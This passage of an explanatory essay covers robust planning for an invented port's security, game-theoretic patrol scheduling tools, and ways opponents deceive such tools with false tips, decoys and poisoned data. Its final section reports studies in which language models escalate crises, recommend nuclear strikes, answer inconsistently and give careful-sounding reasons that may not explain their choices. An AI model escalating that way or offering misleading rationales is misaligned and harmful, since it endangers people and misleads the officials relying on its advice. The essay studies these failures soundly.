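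The planners frame the decision by sorting everything that matters into four groups: the choices they control, the uncertainties they can't control, the measures of success, and the relationships among these. The sorting depends on who is deciding. At the port, the budget is a choice for the owners but an uncertainty for the shift supervisor.

To generate the cases, a computer simulates each plan in each future. A common way to choose the futures is *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides the range of every uncertain number into equal slices and samples from each slice. This doesn't require anyone to estimate how probable the slices are.

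The analysts define failure, then search the results for what the failures have in common. Suppose the director counts anything under 55% as failure. The staff vary the likelihood of a land attack and the effect of the sensors on such an attack, and split the remaining likelihood equally between sea and network attacks.

| Land share | Sensors' cut on land | Protection from B, D, E, F |
|---|---|---|
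| 30% | 40% | 59.4% |
| 50% | 40% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 30% | 52.2% |

Changing either number alone causes no failure, but changing both does. A traditional sensitivity check would not have shown this, because it moves one input at a time. A planner can see the pattern herself when there are only two numbers, but with 20 she needs an algorithm, and Popper names two. The Patient Rule Induction Method starts with a box that contains all the futures and repeatedly shaves a thin slice off one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box. A classification tree splits the futures with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the land share is above 45%. Either method can produce a short description of the conditions that lead to failure, which the staff can then use as a scenario.

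The description is usually incomplete. In a water management study that Davis cites as an example, two regions of the possible futures contained 75% of the existing strategy's failures. In one, the population grew fast and people saved little water voluntarily. In the other, growth was slow and people saved water anyway, so the strategy wasted money. A planner who guarded against only these two regions would still have been exposed to the remaining quarter of the failures.

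**Compare and revise.** The planners change a plan to remove its weakness and test it again. They use probabilities only when comparing the surviving plans, to ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one over another. For the port, plan C, D, E, F is better than plan B, D, E, F only if a land attack is more than one and a half times as likely as a sea attack, which the agencies can debate directly.

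Popper illustrates this step with a chart of four plans, adapted from a study of Israel's natural gas supply. The horizontal axis shows the odds of a stressful scenario, from 1 in 100 to 100 to 1. One plan has the least regret when the odds are low and another when they are high. A third is rarely the best but comes second almost everywhere, so a search for the optimum would probably have discarded it. This third plan is a sensible hedge if nobody can put odds on the scenario.

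### The munitions study

Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied the method to a defence budget problem, choosing the mix of air-launched weapons the United States should stock. They built a fast model that assigns weapons to targets and placed it inside a program that generates 20-year series of military campaigns. They then tested different purchasing strategies against many thousands of these series.

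The researchers began with a broad range of weapon mixes, used the results to design candidates that looked more robust, and stress-tested those. They then looked for scenarios that exposed the candidates' weaknesses. One strategy performed well across a wide range of futures. Its success depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing them after each campaign.

An invented example shows why the rules matter. A ministry keeps 1,000 long-range missiles, fires 600 in one campaign, and can buy 200 a year. If another war starts a year later, it will have 600 missiles. With the same stockpile target, a rule to spend part of the replacement money on a simpler weapon that can be produced faster might leave the ministry better prepared. A study of one war can't show this difference because it ends before anyone restocks.

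The question has become more urgent since. Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?*, a 2026 commentary, cites Pentagon officials who say the United States has used up about half its stock of some offensive weapons, such as Tomahawk cruise missiles. The munitions study doesn't show what to buy now, because Lempert and colleagues meant it as a proof of concept and military technology has changed in ten years. Its finding about restocking should remain valid longer than its preferred mix. RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* proposes the same method to guide the Air Force's investment and modernisation.

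### Plans that can change

Davis draws a broader lesson from two decades of this research. He thinks planners should choose options that provide *flexibility* to take on different missions, *adaptiveness* to new circumstances, and *robustness* to shocks. A patrol boat that can also carry out rescues is flexible. A crew that can change its route in an hour is adaptive, and a control room with its own generator is robust to a power cut.

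He also points out that leaders revisit most strategic decisions, though analysts tend to model them as final. A plan can therefore include later changes and the signal that would trigger each one. The port could buy the boats, sensors and training now for $10 million and hold the other $4 million for six months while the agencies gather intelligence. If a land attack then looks more than twice as likely as a network attack, the port would buy the scanners. Otherwise, it would buy the backup.

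If the officers read the signals correctly, the port ends up with B, C, E, F in the land case and B, D, E, F in the other two. Once the last purchase is in place, the largest regret is 62.6 − 60.05 = 2.55 points, a third of the earlier figure. But in the network case, waiting would leave the port with 31% protection for half a year when it could have had 62%, so its regret for the first year would be 15.3 points. The waiting plan therefore has the smaller worst regret only if the measures last more than two years. Over ten years, its largest average regret is 3.3 points. If the officers misread the signals and buy the scanners in the network case, the regret is 25.5 points a year until someone corrects the mistake.

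Large organisations find it hard to carry out plans like this. Successful leaders often fund the first priority fully before they look at the second, which leaves little for hedges. According to Davis, the Pentagon's habit of seeking consensus makes this worse, because the participants' job is to protect their own offices' programmes. Popper writes that the services negotiate official planning scenarios at such length that nobody wants to reopen them, so any uncertainty left out of the approved set disappears from later work.

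Full exploratory analysis is also impractical for offices that depend on large standard models. Davis suggests exploring widely once with a simple model, then choosing a few test cases that together cover the different kinds of difficulty. A study of fast, long-range conventional strikes ended with three test cases. One demanded speed, one required finding mobile targets, and one involved attacking deeply buried sites. An option that passed all three would probably cope with whatever arose.

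### Objections to the method

Regret depends on which scenarios the staff list. If one agency adds a case of 0.1 for sea, 0.8 for land and 0.1 for the network, the largest regret of B, D, E, F rises to 16.6 points while that of C, D, E, F stays at 11.5, so the recommendation changes. Anyone who wants the scanners can therefore get them recommended by proposing an extreme enough land case.

The ranking by largest regret also depends on which rival plans are on the list, including plans the port would reject. Suppose a supplier offers a $14 million package that prevents 95% of the loss by land and 25% by each of the other routes. It does badly in the network case, where its regret is 22.8 points, so the port won't buy it. But it would give 67% protection in the land case, which raises the largest regret of B, D, E, F to about 12.1. C, D, E, F now comes first, at 11.5.

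Defenders can reply that the package provides real information, since the port could have had 67% and would regret passing it up if the land case came true. That is reasonable when the package is a serious offer, but less convincing when a project team has added it to make another plan look good. The staff can rerun the comparison, leaving out each scenario and each rival plan in turn, and tell the director which ones change the result. If a single case decides the result, she should ask who proposed it and on what evidence.

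Robustness can also cost a lot. With $18 million, the port could buy the boats, scanners, backup, sensors and training, and get at least 66% protection in all three cases. The extra $4 million would remove the weakness on land, but it might save more lives if the port spent it on fire safety. Davis's preference for hedging over fine-tuning is plausible when fine-tuning gains little, as in the sea case, where the top sets are 2.6 points apart, but it doesn't justify every hedge. He also warns that without a firm budget, this style of planning can turn into a search for shortfalls and a request for unlimited money.

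The most serious objection is that a simulation contains only what its builders thought of. The port's staff treat the three routes as separate. But if the perimeter sensors send their alarms over the port's computer network, an attacker could disable them before climbing the fence. The protection that B, D, E, F gives on land would then fall from 49% to 15%. Running more futures with different likelihoods and percentages would not reveal this, because the model has no link between the network and the fence.

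Popper proposes testing plans against rival models as well as different numbers. Analysts can interview people who disagree, record what each thinks causes what, and run the plans under each version. This works even in diplomacy, where no formal models exist. It exposes hidden assumptions, but only those held by at least one interviewee, so interviewing an electrician who knows where the alarm cables are may be more useful than another thousand model runs.

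### What machine learning adds

The most practical gain is speed. If one run of a detailed port simulation takes ten minutes, testing 41 sets against 5,000 futures would take nearly four years on a single computer. The staff could instead run 5,000 well-spread combinations, which would take about 35 days on one computer or a day on 35, and use the results to train a predictor, often called a *surrogate model*, that estimates the rest in seconds.

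The stand-in is least reliable where it has few examples, as with rare failures. The staff should therefore rerun the apparent failures, and some of the narrow successes, in the full simulation.

Davis also warns that a statistical fit will usually miss the most important ideas unless the analyst builds them in. For example, stopping a hostile boat requires someone to detect it, a patrol boat to reach it and a crew that knows what to do. If any of these is missing, the operation fails. A formula that averages the three would still score the operation at 67% if two were perfect and the third was missing. Davis recommends starting from a simple structure that makes sense, here the product of the three parts, and using the detailed model's results to set its coefficients. He finds that 3 to 12 variables are typically enough for the simplest useful description of a system. A director can understand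 and challenge a model of that size.

Language models can help list possible futures. A planner can ask for 100 ways the port's plan might fail and get them within minutes, including some that her colleagues would be embarrassed to suggest. She should check them for near-copies, as she would a list of options, and turn the good ones into numbers or links that the simulation can use. Someone still has to check the model's factual claims, such as whether the sensors and cranes share a network.

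Popper wrote in 2022 that handing the decision itself to an AI system was more a prospect than a real alternative in national security planning. He objected that people can't follow such a system's reasoning and that it can pick up biases from its data. Both objections still apply now that language-model agents draft and recommend plans. More computing power can't make up for a missing record of attacks, either. If a trained model gives a 37% chance of an attack by land, the director should ask which past cases it was trained on. If none were like hers, the figure is a fourth opinion alongside those of the three agencies, and she still has to decide how much protection is enough.

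## Planning against an opponent who reacts

The port's best set so far consists of the boats, the network backup, the perimeter sensors and the training (B, D, E, F). On average, it prevents 58.8% of the loss from an attack. That average assumes that attackers choose their route without looking at the defences. An attacker who has studied the port will come by land, where the set prevents only 49% of the loss.

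If every attacker takes the weakest route, the director should judge each set by its weakest route. The best affordable set is then the boats, the scanners and the backup (B, C, D), which costs $13 million and prevents at least 50% of the loss on every route. But that is only one point better than B, D, E, F on its weakest route, and if attackers don't react, B, C, D prevents 52% on average, nearly seven points less than B, D, E, F. Before she switches, the director needs some idea of how many attackers would study the port before choosing a route.

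Unlike the port's fence, its patrols can go somewhere different each day. An attacker may then watch for months and still not know where the patrol will be when he attacks.

### One patrol and two terminals

A *security game*, or Stackelberg game, models this situation. The defender first commits to a patrol schedule, which may be random. The attacker watches until he knows how often the patrol covers each target, then attacks the target that offers him the most.

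Suppose one patrol has to protect two terminals. The port loses 10 if an attack on the first terminal succeeds and 5 if an attack on the second succeeds, and the attacker gains whatever the port loses. An attack on a guarded terminal fails.

| Schedule | Average loss if he attacks the first | Average loss if he attacks the second | Loss when he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first | 0 | 5 | 5 |
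| Toss a coin each day | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Guard the first two-thirds of the time | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

If the patrol guards the first terminal with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) from an attack there and 5*p* from an attack on the second. Raising *p* protects the first terminal but exposes the second, so the port minimizes the worst expected loss by making the two equal, at *p* = 2/3. This loss is a third lower than if the patrol always guarded the first terminal, and the port needs no extra patrols to achieve it. The attacker gains nothing by learning the odds, because both terminals are equally good targets.

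The coin toss does no better than a fixed guard because it doesn't account for the terminals' values. Guarding in proportion to value isn't always best either. If there were also a third terminal, worth 3, a proportional schedule would guard the first terminal 10/18 of the time, and an attack there would cause an average loss of 4.44. The best schedule never guards the third terminal, because an attacker would gain only 3 there and can expect 3.33 elsewhere.

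The method assumes that the attacker can't see where the patrol is on the day. If he can watch the boat leave and then go to the other terminal, the two-thirds schedule loses 5 on two-thirds of days and 10 on the other days. The average loss is 6.67, compared with 5 for always guarding the first terminal. Random schedules therefore work best against attacks that need long preparation.

For larger problems, a program can take each target in turn and find the patrol probabilities that lead the attacker to choose it at the lowest loss to the defender. It then keeps the solution with the lowest loss. Faster solvers combine these steps into a single integer program.

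### Airport checkpoints and air marshals

ARMOR, a program written at the University of Southern California, began choosing the sites of police checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles International Airport in August 2007. That November, it also began scheduling the dog patrols in the terminals. The police had previously rotated the checkpoints, with some random changes. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) reports that the old schedules never put a checkpoint on the same road two days in a row. An attacker who saw a checkpoint on a road could therefore tell that the road would not have one the next day.

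ARMOR maximises the police's expected payoff against several types of attacker, for example a 20% chance of a well-funded terrorist group and an 80% chance of an amateur. Experts supply the payoffs for each road and attacker type, which depend on the traffic, the possible damage and the attacker's abilities. The program calculates a probability for each deployment and uses these probabilities to draw a random schedule. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) reports that ARMOR warns them when an override conflicts sharply with its probabilities, because frequent overrides would undo the optimisation.

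In simulations, three dog teams that followed ARMOR's schedule scored 1.11 on average, while six teams placed at random with equal odds scored −1.47. But the simulations used the same payoffs and the same calculating attacker that ARMOR used to produce the schedule, so with equal numbers of dog teams, its schedule could not have scored lower than random placement.

The field evidence is also hard to interpret. Police found 4 drug offences at checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008. Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into the increase, since the number of checkpoints also varied. People caught with drugs also aren't necessarily the attackers the police had in mind.

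They did not run a controlled trial, which would have meant alternating the old and new methods for perhaps a year while everything else stayed the same. Anyone watching the airport during such a trial would have seen a mixture of the two methods. Even a perfect trial would have recorded too few attacks to compare them. An airport that suffers one attack in 20 years on average has a 95% chance of getting through a given year without one. Halving the risk raises that chance to about 98%, so a year without an attack is almost no evidence of whether the schedule works.

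The US Federal Air Marshal Service began using a related program, IRIS, in a pilot in October 2009. IRIS assigns marshals to tours of flights that bring them home again and don't overlap. In a test with 2,571 flights, users made 114 entries to score general attributes of flights, instead of entering 10,284 payoffs. IRIS then calculated the payoffs with a method that draws on threat, vulnerability and consequence. The exact calculation is secret, so outsiders can't check whether it counts an attacker's preferences twice, once in the threat score and once in the game.

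Equal-odds scheduling scored 19% lower than IRIS on the largest simulated problem, but the simulation used invented payoffs. The Service evaluated IRIS itself and said that the system met its requirements, but did not release the details.

### Patrols in Boston harbour

Of these systems, the Coast Guard's PROTECT handles the problem most like the invented port's. It began scheduling boat patrols in Boston in April 2011. It sets when each patrol starts, which areas the patrol visits and what the crew does there. A longer activity is more likely to catch an attacker but leaves time for fewer areas. The first design scheduled every target separately. The Coast Guard thought this would micromanage the crews, so the researchers grouped nearby targets into patrol areas.

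*PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012) also changed the model of the attacker. ARMOR's attacker always picks the best target, while PROTECT's follows a *quantal response* model, in which better targets are more likely but not certain to be chosen. The probability that the attacker chooses a target is proportional to e<sup>λ*U*</sup>, where *U* is what he expects to gain there and λ measures how reliably he picks the best target. At λ = 0 he chooses at random. At λ = 1.5, an attacker who can expect 3 from one target and 2 from another picks the better one 82% of the time. With Boston's payoffs, a λ of 0.5 was close to random choice and 4 was close to perfect calculation. The researchers chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range.

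In simulations, this schedule did better over the likely range of λ than one designed for a perfect attacker. It also held up better when crews missed some patrols. A schedule designed for a perfect attacker leaves several targets equally exposed, so a missed patrol at any of them makes that target the weakest. But the simulated attackers all followed the quantal response model, so the simulations didn't test whether real attackers do.

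Patrol records give better evidence. Before it used PROTECT, the Coast Guard patrolled much more on one day of the week than on another, and some valuable areas got few visits on certain days. Afterwards, this weekly pattern disappeared and the valuable areas got steady coverage. The patrols became less predictable, but the records don't show whether any attacker noticed.

A Coast Guard team that plays the part of terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. With no increase in resources, crews also began reporting illicit activity, which nobody had documented before. But the team had also given the crews better guidance on how to patrol, so these improvements can't all be credited to the schedule.

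Users sometimes mistook randomness for a fault. One asked why no patrol had started at 4 am or 4 pm during a 60-day test. If each of 60 patrols is equally likely to start at any of 24 hours, on average about two of those hours will have no patrol starts.

### Poachers who strike often

PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, schedules ranger patrols. It predicts how likely rangers are to find snares in each square kilometre for a given amount of patrolling, then plans routes from the ranger posts. Poaching is common enough to provide data, but few records show it. In a Cambodian sanctuary, only 155 of 43,269 records did, according to *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019). For Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, the best models scored a record with poaching higher than one without it about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

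PAWS can also lower the score of places where its prediction is uncertain. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* reports that this increases snare detection by 30% on average. However, that figure comes from the scoring formula that the cautious plans were designed to maximise, not from snares found in the forest. Predictions also stay uncertain in places that rangers avoid, so rangers should sometimes patrol those places to collect data.

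Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reports that rangers in Cambodia found 5 to 20 times more snares with PAWS, according to Milind Tambe, who leads the project. The increase could be partly due to differences in season or patrol effort. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an eight-month test in Uganda that had a stronger design because rangers visited 27 areas, some with high predicted risk and some with low. If rangers search only the predicted hotspots, nobody learns how many snares they would have found elsewhere.

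Poaching records can also show whether opponents react. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) studied patrols in two Ugandan parks from 2010 to 2016. It estimated how past patrols in a map square affected the chance of finding poaching there later, allowing for current patrol effort and how attractive the square was to poachers. In Queen Elizabeth park, an increase of one standard deviation in patrolling over one year went with about 26% lower odds of finding poaching the next year. Over three months, the odds were about 7% lower. The paper gives no margins of error, but the effect was in the same direction in every comparison.

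The paper also concludes that poachers move to neighbouring squares. The evidence is weaker here because the calculation used past finds of poaching nearby, and a gang already active in the area could produce the same pattern. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) reports the same effect using data on past patrols nearby, which is more direct evidence. A park can still benefit if poachers move from the places with the most animals to places with fewer.

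### Are the tools still in use?

It is unclear whether the airport police, the air marshals and the Coast Guard still use these programs. The Coast Guard was testing PROTECT in New York in August 2012 (U.S. Coast Guard, *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory*, 2012). In February 2015, the start-up Armorway said that the air marshals and the Coast Guard were using its software (socalTECH, *Armorway Applies Game Theory To Real Life*, 2015).

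PAWS became part of SMART in a 2020 update. At the time, more than 800 protected areas used SMART to record patrols. Rangers in Vietnam use SMART today, according to Mongabay's *A targeted data driven approach* (2026), but a park can record its patrols in SMART without using PAWS's predictions.

In *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), Sinha, Fang and colleagues call the deployed systems one of the most successful real-world uses of game theory. Some of these researchers helped build the systems. Adoption is evidence that the tools save work and make schedules less predictable, but it doesn't show that they have prevented attacks.

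### Wrong guesses about the attacker

In the two-terminal example, the two-thirds schedule limits the average loss to 3.33 whatever the attacker does, so the limit holds even if, as critics object, real attackers don't calculate perfectly. The port could do better against some of these attackers, however. Always guarding the first terminal would cut the average loss to 2.5 if the attacker chose a terminal by tossing a coin.

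The danger is greater when the attacker's gains differ from the port's losses. Suppose analysts think he values both terminals equally. If the patrol guards the first terminal 51% of the time, he should prefer the second, and the port expects to lose 2.55. If he attacks the first anyway, through carelessness or because the analysts misjudged him, the average loss is 4.9, compared with 3.33 under the two-thirds schedule.

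Quantal response is one reply to this objection. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) extends it by making an attacker's next choice depend on where he has succeeded or failed before. Such models need data on many past attacks, so they are more useful against poachers than against terrorists.

The payoffs are guesses too. If the second terminal is really worth 8 to both sides, the port loses 5.33 there under the two-thirds schedule. *Robust* versions of the game accept a range for each payoff instead of a single figure. If the analysts say only that the second terminal is worth between 4 and 8, the port can guard the first 56% of the time and lose at most 4.44. If the true value is 5, however, the port still loses 4.44 when it could have lost 3.33.

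The standard game also has only one attack on one target. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) extends it to several attacking and defending drones with limited batteries and payloads. Its algorithm finds a defence within a known distance of the best one, but only on maps that meet certain conditions.

### Adversarial risk analysis

*Adversarial risk analysis* treats the attacker's values, beliefs and abilities as uncertain. The analyst describes a wide range of possible attackers, and a computer works out what each would do in response to a given defence. The share of these attackers who choose a target becomes the probability that it is attacked. These probabilities change when the port considers a different defence, unlike the fixed threat figure in the risk formula.

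For the port, the analysts might estimate that 600 of 1,000 attackers would study the port and take the weakest route, while the other 400 would choose by habit, in the original proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The set B, D, E, F then prevents 0.6 × 49 + 0.4 × 58.75 = 52.9% of the loss, and B, C, D prevents 50.8%. B, C, D becomes the better choice only if more than about 870 of the 1,000 would study the port. The analysts don't know the true number, but they may be able to agree that it is below 870.

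The method also applies to rivals who aren't planning an attack. The United States and its competitors offer military assistance to other countries, which accept whichever offer suits them. *Multipolar Security Cooperation Planning* (Caballero, Gharst and colleagues, 2023) describes current planning of this assistance as ad hoc. It proposes that planners model what each party values, account for their uncertainty about it, and choose the action with the highest expected value. An invented US Air Force case, in which a host country chooses between American assistance and a competitor's, shows how the calculation works. It doesn't test whether the method would predict a real government's choice better than an experienced diplomat would.

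### Deceiving the tool

An opponent can also feed the tool false information. Jain and colleagues explain that if the Los Angeles police think an attack on a particular target is likely, they can raise its value in ARMOR, which then sends more patrols there. An opponent could plant a false tip to draw patrols away from the real target. In the two-terminal example, if a false tip leads the port to raise the second terminal's value from 5 to 10, the program divides the patrol's time equally, and the average loss from an attack on the first terminal rises from 3.33 to 5.

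Decoys waste the defender's capacity. If a smuggler sends harmless containers that look suspicious, each one the crew opens uses up one of its 12 daily inspections. An opponent who can plant or alter the records that a predictor learns from can also change its later scores. This attack, called *poisoned data*, works more slowly than decoys. PAWS learns from the snares that rangers find, so poachers could in principle leave a few snares where they want the rangers to look.

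An and colleagues tested PROTECT against random errors in payoffs, observation and patrols. These tests are useful but don't cover deception, because random errors partly cancel out, while a deceptive opponent chooses the error that helps him most.

ARMOR and IRIS ran on computers with no network connection. This makes tampering harder, but it doesn't stop an officer from typing in a false tip. Other defences include recording where each piece of data came from, limiting who can change it, and checking it against a source that the same opponent is unlikely to control. Random inspections also help, because an opponent can't steer them.

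Checking every record takes too long, so the defender can pick records at random, with a higher chance of picking those that would do the most harm if false. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes using security games in a similar way to plan the oversight of language models, since hostile actors may interfere at any stage of a model's life cycle.

The port can also limit how far one unconfirmed report can change the schedule. Suppose a single tip can raise a terminal's value by at most a fifth, which takes the second terminal from 5 to 6. The patrol then guards the first terminal 62.5% of the time, and a false tip raises the loss there only to 3.75. But if the tip is true and the second terminal is worth 10, the port loses 6.25 there, instead of the 5 it would have lost with a full response. The director has to weigh that larger loss against the risk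 of deception, and the limit should lapse as soon as a second source confirms the tip.

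## Asking a language model what to do

The port's staff have chosen the boats, the sensors and the training, and have $4 million left for either the container scanners or the network backup. The optimiser picks the backup, and the staff can inspect its formula to see why it did and what would change its choice. The director could also describe the port to a language model and ask which to buy. She would have a recommendation and several paragraphs of reasons within seconds, but no formula to inspect.

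A language model generates its answer one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the *temperature* controls how often the software picks an unlikely piece, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. At the usual settings, the same question can get different answers because an early pick affects everything after it. Training shaped the probabilities, but nobody wrote down how many hours of cargo delay are worth one injury, so the director can't look up or correct that rate.

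The model generates its reasons the same way it generates its choice. If it writes that the backup closes the port's biggest gap, that consideration may have led to the choice, or the model may have written it because similar sentences often accompany such choices in its training text. The software does not check the stated reason against the calculation that produced the choice.

### Early simulated crises

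Most of the evidence on how models advise in a crisis comes from games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games in which copies of one model controlled eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27 that ranged from trade deals to nuclear strikes. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten times from each of three starting points: a quiet world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

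The researchers gave every action a score, from −2 for de-escalation through 4 for posturing to 60 for a nuclear strike. GPT-3.5 escalated most, with its average score per nation rising from about 10 to 26 in the quiet world. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the jumps. In the quiet world, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in about 0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, which justified one strike with the words "We have it! Let's use it," used them in 7%.

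The escalation score is an imperfect proxy. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 in the quiet world without a single violent act, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 despite its nuclear strikes, so a buyer who ranked the two by score would have preferred the model that used nuclear weapons. Llama-2-Chat took only about a third as many actions, and frequent posturing can add up to more points than a rare attack.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The game was a two-move crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams of players, in 80 games for each version of the set-up. The study found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of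 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 teams, however, the test could easily miss a modest difference.

Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Yet no model's choices changed significantly when the researchers described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised discussion.

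### Asking the same question again

A planner who asks a model once can't tell whether it would give the same advice if asked again. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tests this with the same Taiwan crisis, but with answers in the models' own words. The researchers ran 20 simulations each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair.

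Their measure is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Swapping words for synonyms gives an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences gives 0.17, and changing the meaning gives 0.37. All five models scored high enough to indicate that their answers differed in substance, and GPT-4 was the least consistent. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem, because for most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the answers more than random sampling had. However, the measure compares texts rather than decisions, so two answers that recommend the same steps with different details would count as partly inconsistent.

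Answers are easier to compare when the options are fixed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, about half of them on how far to escalate a crisis. The researchers work for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and Scale AI. They varied the country the model advised and the wording of the scenario to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times, with the options in random order, to eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B.

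On the escalation prompts, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. Models can be fairly consistent and still get a figure this low, because a model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time will repeat it five times in a row only 44% of the time. More worryingly, in 24% of cases the five answers included both a nuclear option (a threat or a strike) and a non-nuclear one. These mixed cases produced 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers. An official who asked DeepSeek once and was advised to make a nuclear threat would usually have seen different advice within a few more tries.

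A model that answers consistently isn't necessarily restrained. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, while Claude never recommended it.

### What changes the answer

Advice should change when a relevant fact changes. In the escalation scenarios, the eight models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the same advice might not suit them all. They also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the share of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, with no significant change for the others.

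An answer that depends on the language of the analysis is harder to defend. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a contest against a country with no nuclear weapons. Launching a nuclear strike would guarantee victory with no retaliation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini Pro 3.1 and Flash 3, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. Each answered 30 times for every combination of three scenarios and four languages.

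When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then kept the question in English but added an instruction to reason in either English or Japanese. Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to use English and 37% when told to use Japanese. The jump from 40% to 93% may matter most to planners, because an instruction to reason in English seems harmless and someone might easily add it to a prompt. Gemini Pro also launched less often in Japanese when it was already winning. Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in either language.

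Deadlines may have a similar effect. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers, against one another and against copies of themselves, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a 30-step ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. The highest step it reached in a typical game rose from nuclear posturing to beyond a threat of strategic nuclear attack.

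If those six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, there would be about a 3% chance that none fell in the four games without a deadline. So luck is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline may not be the cause either, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games with a deadline also differed in what the two sides were fighting over.

Payne's count of all-out nuclear wars includes two that GPT-5.2 did not choose. Both times, the model chose a lower step, and a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the top. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

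### Reasons that may not explain

The text that a model writes before its answer can affect the answer, as Touchent's language instruction shows. Similarly, choices became more aggressive when Lamparth and colleagues made the simulated discussions longer. But even a reason that influences an answer may not fully explain it. In the arms-control questions of the nuclear benchmark, Llama picked the second of two options 65% of the time, although the order was random. Someone who read the explanation for a single answer would probably not learn that position had mattered.

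Touchent compared Sonnet's stated reasons with its choices in the 30 English runs in which its side was already winning. Sonnet used moral words such as "genocide" or "civilians" in 13 runs and launched in one of them. It launched in 11 of the other 17. Moral words were clearly associated with restraint, but Sonnet wrote its reasons and decision together, so the comparison can't show that the moral argument caused the restraint. Touchent also chose the moral words after looking at the answers, so the link may look stronger than it would have with a list fixed in advance.

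Language models can choose to escalate even when their answers sound careful, so a reviewer who judges the answers by tone can be misled. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. In another, GPT-5.2 described a campaign of several nuclear strikes as controlled and limited to military targets.

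### How far the games can be trusted

In a game, nobody dies and the instructions often reward winning. Touchent told the models that the leadership expected to win, and made a launch the surest way to do so. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that launches under these conditions may be playing the game it was given. This may also explain one of Payne's most striking results, that no model picked any of the eight concessions in about 650 choices. Conceding may be bad play in a contest that ends with a winner and a loser. But real users also tell models to win, and they may not notice what else that instruction encourages.

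The list of options also affects the results. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 30 simulations each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, ten in each of three regions. Six nations took up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. Llama ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. The region made little difference.

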